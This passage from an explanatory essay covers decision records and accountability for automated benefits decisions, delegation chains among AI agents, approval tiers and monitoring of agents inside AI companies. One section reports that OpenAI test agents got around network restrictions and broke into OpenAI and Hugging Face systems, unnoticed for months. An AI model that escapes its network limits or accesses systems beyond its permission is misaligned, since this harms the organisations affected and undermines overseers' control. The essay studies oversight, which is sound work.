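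| Evidence and its scope | Accuracy at predicting investigations; no test against proven fraud |
| Way to challenge or repair it | Ask for new labels based on proven cases |
| Consequence for later use | Officers may use the score to choose claims for review, but not to suspend payments |

An agency that received this entry would know that 0.82 was not the probability of fraud. However, the contract is a design proposal that Kadir and colleagues have neither built nor tested. The data team would also have to recognise that it had changed the meaning of fraud, and people who make this sort of mistake usually don't notice it. The contract has no field for how much time a reviewer had.

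*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines a process as reviewable if the organisation keeps records that let others assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The paper divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The records therefore begin with why the organisation wanted the system and continue to later audits and what it disclosed to outsiders.

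The approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an authority reached a decision rather than whether it was right. For example, a court may ask whether the authority relied on irrelevant information, or whether the official with the power to decide left the decision entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often check this without understanding how a model works.

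They consider it essential to record what actually happens when people use a system, because daily practice often differs from manuals and specifications. At the benefits agency, a reviewer would learn about the 35-minute slot only from such a record.

Cobbe and colleagues call for information that is accurate, relevant to the people who will ask for an account, proportionate to their needs, and comprehensible to them, rather than a fixed list of fields. Recording everything would not meet these criteria, since reviewers might not find what matters and a leak could expose vulnerable people. An incomplete record can direct attention to the wrong cause. If the agency recorded the officer's name and the 11 seconds but not the manager's target, the officer would look careless, and the record would help to create a moral crumple zone.

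For a single suspension, the Reversal Register is the best starting point because its entries describe the moment of decision. An appeal body would also need the names of the people who set the rules and the workload, the kind of organisational detail Cobbe and colleagues want. The handoff contract would add an explanation of what the score means.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation using the system. *Record Keeping*, a guide to these requirements, notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record, which depends on the risk assessment and the system's purpose.

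The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item supports Article 14's rule that two people must verify each match.

In Angela Lipps's case, a record of the input data might have been more useful than the verifiers' names. A log entry would have shown Fargo's detectives that the software had searched with the photograph on a fake ID, not their own surveillance images, if West Fargo's police had passed the entry on with the match. Her lawyers would have known from the names whom to question, but not what the verifiers had compared or for how long.

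Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which must monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, gives the minimum period as six months. (The guide also applies the biometric list to every high-risk system, which makes the Act appear much stricter than it is.)

Keeping logs for six months is enough if a claimant appeals on day 12. But under Robodebt, people had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could make the same demand with no record of its own decision, unless another law required it to keep one.

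The biometric list doesn't apply to benefits systems, so a vendor might comply with Article 12 by logging scores, errors and software versions without recording whether an officer had the power to object. Janssen accepts that such a log may satisfy part of Article 12, and bases the legal argument mainly on Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. An agency can't show that an officer was able to intervene if its log doesn't record the officer's authority or the time available.

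Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular format for logs. Neither article applies to benefits systems yet, so no court can have ruled on how an agency must prove that it complied with them.

### One suspension in two records

Suppose the claimant sends in her payslips on day 5, and her appeal eventually succeeds. The agency's ordinary log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | User |
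|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00:00 | Score of 0.82 saved | Fraud model |
| Day 1, 14:02:10 | File opened | Officer 417 |
| Day 1, 14:02:21 | Suspension approved | Officer 417 |
| Day 2, 09:00:00 | Payment suspended | Payment system |
| Day 5, 10:30:00 | Document received | Claimant |
| Day 12, 09:20:00 | Document opened | Officer 417 |
| Day 12, 16:40:00 | Appeal received | Claimant |
| Day 26, 11:15:00 | Payment resumed | Appeals officer 8 |

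An authority record of the same suspension would contain more about the conditions in which people acted:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority state | The system suspends payment unless an officer objects |
| Rule in force | Suspension rule, version 3, which the policy director adopted a year earlier |
| Threshold | A score of 0.80, which the head of fraud control set four months earlier |
| Score and model | 0.82 from model version 4.2; the vendor describes the score as the probability of fraud |
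| Officer and power | Officer 417, with full name; could object to any suspension under a delegation in force on day 1 |
| Workload | 180 claims in 35 minutes, a target set by the team manager |
| Information on screen | Claimant's name, type of benefit and score; no reasons for the score and no payslips |
| Options on screen | Approve with one click, or object with a written note |
| Intervention window | 09:00 on day 1 to 09:00 on day 2; the claim reached the officer at 13:50 on day 1 |
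| Time spent | 11 seconds |
| Action and reason | Approval, with no reason |
| Result if nobody acts | Payment stops when the window closes |
| Effect | Payment stopped at 09:00 on day 2 |
| Later evidence | Payslips reached officer 417's queue on day 5; the officer had the power to restore payment but did not open them until day 12 |
| Reversal | On day 26, appeals officer 8 restored the payment and the arrears because the payslips matched the claim |

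An appeal body could learn some things from either record, but it would need the authority record for most of what it has to decide:

| Question | Could the body answer it from the log? | From the authority record? |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the suspension, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| How long was the file open before the approval? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the payment have stopped without the approval? | No | Yes |
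| Could the officer have stopped it, and until when? | No | Yes |
| Was the officer's delegation in force? | No | Yes |
| What information did the officer have? | No | Yes |
| Who set the threshold and the pace? | No | Yes |
| Who could have restored the payment from day 5? | No | Yes |
| Was the time available enough for a proper check? | No | No |
| Did the score measure fraud? | No | No |

Both records include the 11 seconds, but only the authority record shows that the team manager had allowed less than 12 seconds per claim. It also identifies the officials who set the threshold and the default rule, so the appeal body would know whom else to question.

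The payslips lay unread from day 5 to day 12. The appeal body should ask for the officer's workload over that week before blaming the officer, because the manager may have left the officer no time to read incoming documents either.

The authority record also repeats the vendor's description of the score, so it would preserve the mistake about investigations and fraud and make it look official. The agency would need the information in the handoff contract to correct the mistake.

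The 11 seconds also show only how long the file was open. An officer might leave a file open for 40 minutes while eating lunch, or recognise an obvious error in five seconds.

### Making the record complete

An authority record has to begin when the intervention window opens, rather than when somebody acts, as an ordinary log entry does, so that the record exists even if nobody responds. If no officer opened a claim, the record would show that the window closed without action and that the default rule stopped the payment. Similarly, the recorder in a car with automated lane keeping stores each request for the driver to take over as well as the response.

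The software should also preserve the rule as it stood when the system acted. If the record only linked to the agency's current settings, it would become misleading once the head of fraud control raised the threshold to 0.85. A later reader would see that the system had suspended a claim scoring 0.82, below the threshold shown, and would conclude that the software had malfunctioned. Storing each rule's version number and old text avoids this.

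Eight of the 15 fields in each claim's record are the same for all 180 claims in this batch: the authority state, rule, threshold, officer, workload, information on screen, options and default result. The agency can store these once and link each claim to them. The other seven fields differ from claim to claim, so shared storage would take 8 + (7 × 180), or 1,268 entries, compared with 2,700 for a full copy of every record. Software could fill in most of the entries, but people would have to write the reasons for approvals and reversals.

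Officers already have to write a note when they object, but not when they approve. If the agency required a reason for approvals too, officers would have something to explain to an appeal body. But with 12 seconds per claim, they would probably paste in the same sentence every time, so the agency would have to allow more time for the reasons to be worth reading.

### Decision artifacts and admission logs

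Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, measured the difference between two types of record in software infrastructure. An admission controller checks one proposed action against a set of policies, allows or refuses it, and logs the verdict. Chernov's prototype starts with a goal and several possible ways to achieve it. It eliminates the options that break a policy, ranks the rest and chooses one. It then stores a "decision artifact", which lists the options, the reason for each rejection and the basis for the choice.

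Chernov tested the prototype on published policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Ten of the policies came with one example that complied and one that didn't, and the prototype had to choose between them. Chernov then considered whether an auditor could answer six questions from each record alone:

| Audit question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
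| Did the system allow the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that complied? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor reproduce the decision and check it? | Yes | No |

On average, the artifact was enough for 6.0 of the six questions and the log for 2.0.

Chernov chose the questions, and they suit the artifact. An admission controller receives only one proposal, so its log can't list alternatives. The result shows that keeping the alternatives makes more questions answerable, but not that the artifact is three times as useful to an auditor. Ten decisions about software settings are also a small sample, as Chernov acknowledges.

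The perfect score doesn't mean the record was complete. Chernov's own design calls for seven types of content. An example from the prototype fully records the options, the reasons for rejection and the basis for the choice. It partly records the goal, the policy versions and the plan, and it omits the conditions in force when the system made the decision. None of the six questions depends on those conditions.

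The questions also leave out the people involved. An auditor of the benefits agency would want to know who wrote the policy and whether anyone could have stopped the decision, but the example artifact records neither. If Chernov had added those two questions, the artifact would have scored six out of eight on this example.

Reproducing the decisions worked for all ten, which is more impressive. But the check only confirms that, according to the system's own record, it chose the highest-ranking option that had passed the policies. An auditor could reproduce a decision perfectly and still miss that the system had applied a policy wrongly or ranked the options badly.

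The comparison gives the benefits agency a reason to decide which questions the record must answer before choosing its fields. The agency shouldn't choose the questions alone, because it could easily pick ones that its existing log already answers. Appeal bodies and claimants' advisers are more likely to ask about what the log leaves out.

The authority record must also include the options available to the person deciding. In a benefits case, the officer's screen offered two options, to approve the suspension or to object. An appeal body could see from the record that the screen had no option to keep paying the claimant while the officer asked for her payslips.

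## Delegation through AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that receives a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. It may also pass part of the work to another agent. Unlike the officer reviewing suspensions, who had two buttons, an agent has no fixed set of options.

One instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, and the person who gave it usually hasn't approved any of them individually. The identity that carries out an action may also differ from the one that authorised it, so a payment system may receive a command from an agent that the agency's staff have never heard of.

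Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary access controls can't manage AI agents because they check one request at a time from one user. An agent allowed to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by email without exceeding either permission.

### From an instruction to a changed payment

In an invented case, a caseworker at a benefits agency has 30 housing claims to update. At 10:00 she tells a planning agent to bring the payments into line with the new rents. The planning agent checks a register of landlords, finds 12 claims whose rents differ from those in the register, and passes them to a payments agent. At 10:14 the payments agent cuts one claimant's housing payment from €740 to €620 a month. The register was wrong because it listed the rent for a smaller flat in the same building.

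A delegation chain is the sequence of grants through which authority reaches the person or system that finally acts. This one has four:

| Grant | Scope | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency to caseworker | Change any housing payment in her district | When she leaves the post | The director can withdraw it |
| Caseworker to planning agent | Change the 30 listed payments by up to €150 a month each | 17:00 that day | The caseworker or director can withdraw it |
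| Planning agent to payments agent | Change 12 of those payments, with the same limit | 10:20 | The caseworker, the director or the planning agent can withdraw it |
| Payments agent to payment system | Change one payment from €740 to €620 | After one use | Nobody can withdraw it once the change is made |

Every grant of authority permitted the cut, but no person had decided that this claimant should receive €620. The caseworker had not specified a source for the new rents, and the planning agent chose the register.

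Narrowing the authority at each step limited the possible damage. The payments agent could remove at most €1,800 a month from 12 claimants. With the planning agent's full authority, it could have removed €4,500 a month from 30. But a limit on the amount allows a mistaken cut of €120 as readily as a correct one.

Revocation is harder to get right. Suppose the director moves the caseworker to another team at 10:12 and withdraws her power over housing payments. The payments agent's grant runs until 10:20, so the software might still accept the cut at 10:14. A shorter grant would reduce this risk. But the planning agent could keep issuing new grants until 17:00 unless the software checked at each renewal that the caseworker still had the power to delegate.

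### Token exchange and the actor claim

Software often proves its authority with an access token, a digital pass issued by an authorisation server. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for these tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020, RFC 8693) defines how a program can exchange one token for another, including when it acts for someone else.

The specification allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the caseworker. The agency's payment log would then make her a moral crumple zone by recording the cut as her own, even though she never saw the figure.

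With delegation, the token identifies the caseworker as the subject and the payments agent as the actor, in a field called the actor claim. Earlier actors can be nested inside this claim, so the planning agent would appear inside the payments agent's claim.

This is more informative, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the nested actors are only informational. The payment system isn't supposed to use them to decide whether to allow a change, and RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain over several exchanges. Tallam adds that the specification doesn't require authority to shrink, so a program can request and receive a token with more power than an intermediary in the chain had.

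Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for keeping the delegation chain intact. In three, the authorisation server attests to the chain, and in the other three, each actor also signs its own step. Either way, the next recipient may see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, so an agency can hide details that a recipient doesn't need. Prasad and colleagues recommend tokens that last between one and ten minutes.

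Even a signed chain shows only one path of delegation. If the planning agent had also asked a third agent to email the landlord, the token for the payment wouldn't show it. An investigator would have to collect the server's records for the whole job, and the proposal doesn't guarantee that these would show every branch. The proposal is also still a draft, and the June 2026 version from Prasad and colleagues expires in December unless they renew or replace it.

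Two related proposals address other weaknesses. In *OAuth Actor Receipts*, McGuinness notes that without signed evidence from earlier steps, a recipient has to trust the latest token issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. The proposed receipts would supply that evidence. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify types of actor. An appeal body could therefore have the complete chain and still not know which actors in it were people.

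### The five-plane evidence record

Tallam's architecture, from June 2026, checks the whole chain before each action. A "reasoning plane" decides whether the action may proceed, and four other planes enforce the decision on the network, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, send it to a person, change its details, reduce the agent's powers, wait for a condition to be met or reverse something already done.

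For each member of the chain, the system stores what that member was allowed to do, when it passed authority on and when the grant expires. The authority left at the end is whatever all the grants have in common:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here each K is the set of actions that one member's unexpired permissions allow. No grant can add a power or extend a deadline. Someone who took over the payments agent could change only the 12 payments, by at most €150 each, and only until 10:20.

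Each decision produces an evidence record with six parts. For the cut to €620, it might contain:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | The caseworker, the planning agent and the payments agent, with the powers, time and expiry of each grant |
| Decision | Allow the change |
| Policy applied | Agents may change a housing payment by up to €150 without further approval |
| Enforcement | Confirmation from each of the four planes |
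| Links | Identifiers for the caseworker's request and the planning agent's own records |
| Seal | A digital signature that exposes later alterations |

This record connects the action to the grants that covered it, as Janssen's criterion requires. It would show an appeal body that the caseworker delegated the power to make the cut and that an agent made it. The appeal body could learn what she had asked for only by following the link to her request, and only if the agency had kept the request. The record also has no field for who wrote the €150 rule or whether the caseworker had a chance to see the cut before it took effect.

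Another weakness is that the cut at 10:14 could still go through despite the revocation at 10:12. Tallam's chain is designed to preserve the powers that people held when they delegated, even if they have since lost them. The checking procedure removes expired permissions but has no separate step for revoked ones, so the agency would have to add one to its own policy.

Tallam tested the core of the design in software. In a thousand synthetic workflows, the system worked out what might have happened from incomplete sets of records, and it never ruled out an action that had taken place. This would help an auditor who can't obtain every record. But Tallam hasn't yet evaluated the full design with live agents, and supports the design's main guarantees with structural arguments rather than formal proofs.

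Some actions can't be reversed even when they are recorded. Software can restore the €120, but it can't unsend an email or cancel a late fee that the claimant's landlord has already charged. Tallam would therefore require explicit permission for actions that nobody can undo.

### Approval tiers

If the caseworker had to approve everything the agents do as a safeguard, she might spend longer on approvals than she would updating the claims herself. If the agents use tools or run searches 40 times for each of the 30 claims, she would have 1,200 requests to approve. At ten seconds each, that would take her three hours and 20 minutes.

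Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, reserve approval for riskier actions. Their design is for security teams in financial institutions and has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical actions | What the system needs before it proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches, summaries and other reversible support work | Nothing |
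| 2 | Medium-impact or reversible measures, or those where the agent's confidence matters | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, and those that affect customers or bind the organisation legally | Approval from a named person, with a recorded reason |

In one example, an agent finds an email that asks for a transfer of €184,000 and seems to impersonate a client. The agent rates the case as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment. This falls into tier 2, so the work stops until an analyst countersigns.

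The benefits agency could put all changes to payments in tier 3, because such changes affect claimants. The caseworker would then have 12 requests to consider instead of 1,200. If each request showed the old rent, the new rent and the source, she would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong flat.

However, the main agent in this design assigns the tier itself, based on factors such as severity and confidence. An agent that has confused two flats may be just as confident that the change is routine. It would be safer for the agency to have a fixed rule, outside the agent's control, that sends every reduction to a person. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test how accurately the system assigns tiers but haven't done so yet.

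### Taking control and giving it back

A person can also intervene while an agent is working. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified several kinds of control. Users can interrupt an agent, or take over the browser or a step of the task. Some systems have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly when the agent visits a sensitive site, such as a bank's. Other systems let users write rules for when the agent must ask for approval. These rules take precedence over settings that let an agent approve its own actions, such as "auto-run" in the coding tool Cursor.

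Stopping an agent halfway can create new problems. If the caseworker interrupts after seven of the 12 payments have changed, the software has to finish the current change, abandon it or reverse the earlier ones. If she corrects a payment herself and then hands the task back, the agent may overwrite her correction unless it has a record of it. Feng and colleagues treat safe rollback and the steps after a takeover as open design problems. They also warn that watch mode doesn't guarantee attention, and compare it to requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

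Their study covers which controls exist but not how often people use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, includes a figure that suggests why people might switch approvals off. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time while they wait for human input. This shows how much time a company could hope to save by asking people less often, though not how often users approve, interrupt or auto-approve an agent's actions.

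The benefits agency should therefore itself measure what share of payment changes ran without individual approval, how long people spent on the approvals they gave, and how many interruptions came early enough to matter. It would also have to plant some errors, as with its officers, to find out whether anyone was really checking.

### The autonomy-threshold theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a mathematical proof that, in certain groups of people and agents, nobody can properly be responsible for the outcome beyond a certain level of autonomy. This is a formal version of the responsibility gap. If the proof is correct, better records and controls would achieve less in such groups.

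The proof applies only where people and agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a loop forms when the planning agent instructs the payments agent, the caseworker comments on the results, and the planning agent changes its plan in response. If work flows only one way, as it did in the original example, the proof doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

An agent's autonomy is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. Λ is the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in the loop.

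Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who causally contributed can receive a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

According to the proof, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because the agents' independent choices are too hard to predict. Nobody outside the loop has any causal effect on these outcomes, so outsiders get no share. In a loop with n members, the shares can therefore total at most n(1 − Λ). They can't reach 1 if

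Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three members, the threshold for Λ is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.72, each member can take a share of at most 28%, or 84% in total, which leaves 16% unassigned. The paper's invented hospital is far below the threshold at 0.175. Its invented trading firm is just below at 0.621, and raising that to 0.700 would leave 10% unassigned.

The final step is arithmetic, but the conclusion depends heavily on the conditions. They allow software to hold a share of responsibility, although software can't be accountable in Bovens's sense. If only the caseworker can hold a share, she can take at most 1 − Λ. Any autonomy above zero then leaves a gap, so 0.667 is no longer a meaningful threshold.

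The foreseeability condition also assigns too little responsibility for unlikely harms. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on a trip. If he kills someone, the condition would limit his responsibility to 0.01%, even though no AI was involved. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and an unlikely harm can be. Rare harms also undermine the paper's claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

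Another odd result is that larger loops have higher thresholds. A loop of ten could have an autonomy of up to 0.9, because ten small shares can add up to a whole. Yet a forum trying to find out who did what will usually find ten contributors harder to deal with than three.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions in a simulation of 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. But the simulation calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the proof, so it could confirm only that the model was internally consistent. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't show whether the model fits real systems.

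Above the threshold, they suggest giving responsibility to groups instead of individuals, and leave the method to a later paper. They mention joint and several liability as a precedent, under which a court can hold several defendants each liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. A claimant could then recover full damages from the agency, which could pursue the software vendor for the vendor's share. This works because the agency and the vendor can both appear in court and pay. An AI agent can't do either, so its share of a group's responsibility would have to fall on a person or an organisation.

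### A prior duty on the deploying body

The theorem leaves out the organisation that deployed the agents, which is the most obvious candidate for accountability. In the model, actions outside the loop don't change how its members behave, so outsiders have no causal effect on the outcomes in question. This is unrealistic for the benefits agency, which chose the agents, gave them access to payments and set the limit at €150 instead of €50.

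Suppose the law required the agency to test the agents before using them, limit what they could change and keep a way to reverse mistakes. Then the agency's decision to deploy them would count as an action that contributed to the cut, so the agency would meet the attributability condition.

As with the fraud scores, the agency could have foreseen that some cuts would be wrong, though not this one. If 1% of changes are wrong, errors are independent, and the agents make 500 changes a month, the chance of at least one mistake is over 99%. The theorem assigns responsibility for types of outcome, not individual events. If the type is "the agents wrongly cut somebody's payment this month", the agency could bear almost all the responsibility, even under the strict foreseeability condition.

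A prior duty to test and limit its agents would also change what audits of the agency can achieve. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits can't close the gap while the agents' autonomy stays the same. But an audit could establish whether the agency met this duty, and a forum could judge the agency on that without tracing every influence inside the loop.

Even if proper testing would have missed the failure, the law could make the agency pay without blaming it, as British law generally does with the insurers of self-driving cars. Liability without fault drops the foreseeability condition. This is consistent with the theorem, and a claimant who has lost €120 a month would probably prefer it to leaving part of the responsibility with nobody.

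### Handing over work inside AI companies

AI companies are delegating whole areas of work to agents. Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" for the transfer of AI research and development to a company's own agents. They divide research and development into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it, and consider the Handoff complete when no person takes part in any of these.

Delegation to AI agents has gone furthest in carrying out tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

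Human review is much rarer. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. After further filtering by software, people review about 50. Together these figures imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about one in a million or fewer. (This is only the monitoring of agents for harmful behaviour. Employees may see other parts of the agents' output as they work.)

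No company could have people read every transcript, but a company could choose to have them read many more. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing all 100,000 flagged ones would take about 476 people working 35 hours a week, and reading 50 million would take about 238,000 people.

Decision-making is the least advanced part. The report's summary cites the 26% figure as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Its detailed discussion is more cautious and says that people still set the direction and control the most consequential approvals. An agent can lead a research task without having the authority to release a model, so the 26% is weak evidence that companies have given that authority away.

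Outsiders find these changes hard to follow because companies publish figures voluntarily and choose their own measures. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, while Anthropic reported the share of work led by agents. Because these measures differ, nobody can tell from them whether OpenAI has delegated more than Anthropic.

Pistillo and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for disclosure in November 2026. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would set up a task force to write it quickly. Companies would report to the government, publish the information in their safety reports, or do both. The first measures would focus on review and decision-making. A common standard would let governments compare companies and notice when people stopped making certain decisions. The standard alone wouldn't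 give anyone the power to reverse that change or show who had approved it.

### A named person for each decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a named person own every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. These instructions may remain in force long after the person who gave them has moved on.

The company would start a record before acting on the decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

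Events at OpenAI show why accountability requires more than a record of the final decision. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

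Nobody approved the break-in, so there was no approver to name. Under the proposal, there could still be a named owner for the decision to run the tests, the choice of network restrictions and the judgement that the traffic in May was minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues specifically want records of earlier decisions like these.

They argue for starting with voluntary publication because a company can do it without waiting for its competitors. In support, they examined 50 older mechanisms, including football referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted. The finding shows that a small start can work, but not how often, because small rules that led nowhere are less likely to be on such a list.

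A named owner could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the owner to be senior and by judging the quality of the decision instead of its outcome. An owner who disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing could use that record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

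Seniority doesn't give the owner time to check. An executive who approves a model after reading only summaries written by agents is in much the same position as the officer with 180 claims. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If both times kept falling, outsiders would have reason to ask what the named person had been able to examine.

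## What records achieve once they exist

If an AI company published how long it took to check its systems, outsiders would have reason to ask questions, but nobody would have to answer them. A record has consequences only if someone can read it, question the people responsible, correct the decision and impose a sanction where one is due. In the benefits case, different people hold these powers, and the agency holds the record.

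### What each reader can obtain

The claimant can start with a data access request. Under the GDPR, the agency must give her a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month. That should include the score of 0.82 and the times when staff opened her file, but probably not officer 417's name. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. The team manager's target of 180 claims in 35 minutes isn't data about the claimant, so the agency could leave it out.

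She could ask for the target under a freedom of information law, which covers a public body's general documents. British authorities normally have 20 working days to answer. They can refuse if the search would cost too much or if disclosure would make crime harder to detect. An agency might well use the second ground to keep its fraud threshold secret. These laws mostly don't cover private companies, so they are little use to a driver suspended by a platform.

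People can read public algorithm registers without making a request. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British government departments must publish an entry for each significant tool that explains what the tool does and how people oversee it. The claimant might learn from such an entry that an officer can stop any suspension, but not that the officer in her case had 11 seconds to consider hers.

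An appeal body can examine an individual case more closely. In British benefit appeals, the agency must send the tribunal every relevant document it holds, and the tribunal can demand further documents and summon witnesses. In civil litigation, each side generally has to disclose even documents that damage its own case, but few people can afford to sue over a month's benefit.

| Reader | What they can usually obtain | What they can change |
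|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Her own data and some general policies | Nothing directly, though she can appeal or complain |
| An appeal body | Documents and witnesses relevant to her case | Her payment |
| A data protection regulator | The agency's records of how it uses personal data, on its premises if necessary | The system, by ordering changes, banning a use of data or imposing a fine |
| An internal auditor | Almost anything the agency holds | Nothing directly, though managers may act on a report |

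Nobody listed in this table can both restore the claimant's payment and change the rule that stopped it. Suppose the appeal body learns that the officer had less than 12 seconds per claim. It can help this claimant, but the other 179 people in the batch had equally short reviews, and most of them may never appeal. The law could require the appeal body to send such a finding to a regulator and require the agency to re-examine the whole batch.

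Reading a record also takes far more effort than creating one. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", or how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as it uses a system more. For example, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, while a patient had to file an appeal to dispute a single rejection.

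Even a clear explanation may not help the claimant challenge the system. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. The agency might tell the claimant that it would have kept paying her if she had reported her earnings weekly. She could then do so, but she still wouldn't know whether the rule was reasonable, and the agency would have gained some power over how she behaves. Publishing technical details mainly helps experts who can interpret them. Pamuk argues that governments should justify the whole system in terms the public can understand and contest, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. The agency would then have to defend the number of honest claimants it expects to suspend.

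### Horizon's two sets of records

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when the organisation making an accusation also controls access to the records. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract. From 2000 they did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built and operated. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted after the system made it look as though money was missing.

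A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled on its Horizon computer system. His ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, described two sources of information about what had happened in a branch. Fujitsu kept an audit store that recorded every keystroke and that nobody was supposed to be able to alter. The Post Office mostly relied instead on management data, including reports from a system called Credence.

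Credence and the audit data could conflict. In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09. According to Credence, the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged him for it. He paid, but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that Horizon, not the subpostmaster, had generated the reversal. Fraser pointed out that the Post Office would have kept the money if the subpostmaster had not pursued the matter.

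In a 2011 review, the accountants Ernst & Young found that several Credence users could alter reports, including some that the Post Office might use as audit evidence, without a documented request, test or approval. One of the Post Office's witnesses wrongly believed that Credence recorded every keystroke.

The Post Office argued that consulting the audit store for every correction would be slow and expensive. Fraser accepted this for routine corrections but saw no good reason to skip the check when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, let alone when the Post Office suspended or prosecuted someone. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, which may have discouraged the Post Office from asking.

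### Changes from outside the branch

Fujitsu's support staff could also change branch accounts remotely. Fraser credited the evidence of Richard Roll, who had worked there in Horizon's early years, with finally bringing out the facts. In the first version of Horizon, staff could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter system, so it could look as though someone in the branch had entered it. A subpostmaster who disputed such an entry would seem to be denying their own work.

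The *Remote Access Rider*, by the Post Office's solicitors, Bond Dickinson, states that subpostmasters could identify "balancing transactions", a type of correction that Fujitsu could insert, in a log available to them. This assurance covered only one kind of change. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Coyne 2 Report*, the firm's later summary of evidence from the claimants' computer expert, lists support records that he interpreted as showing Fujitsu amending, rebuilding and deleting branch data.

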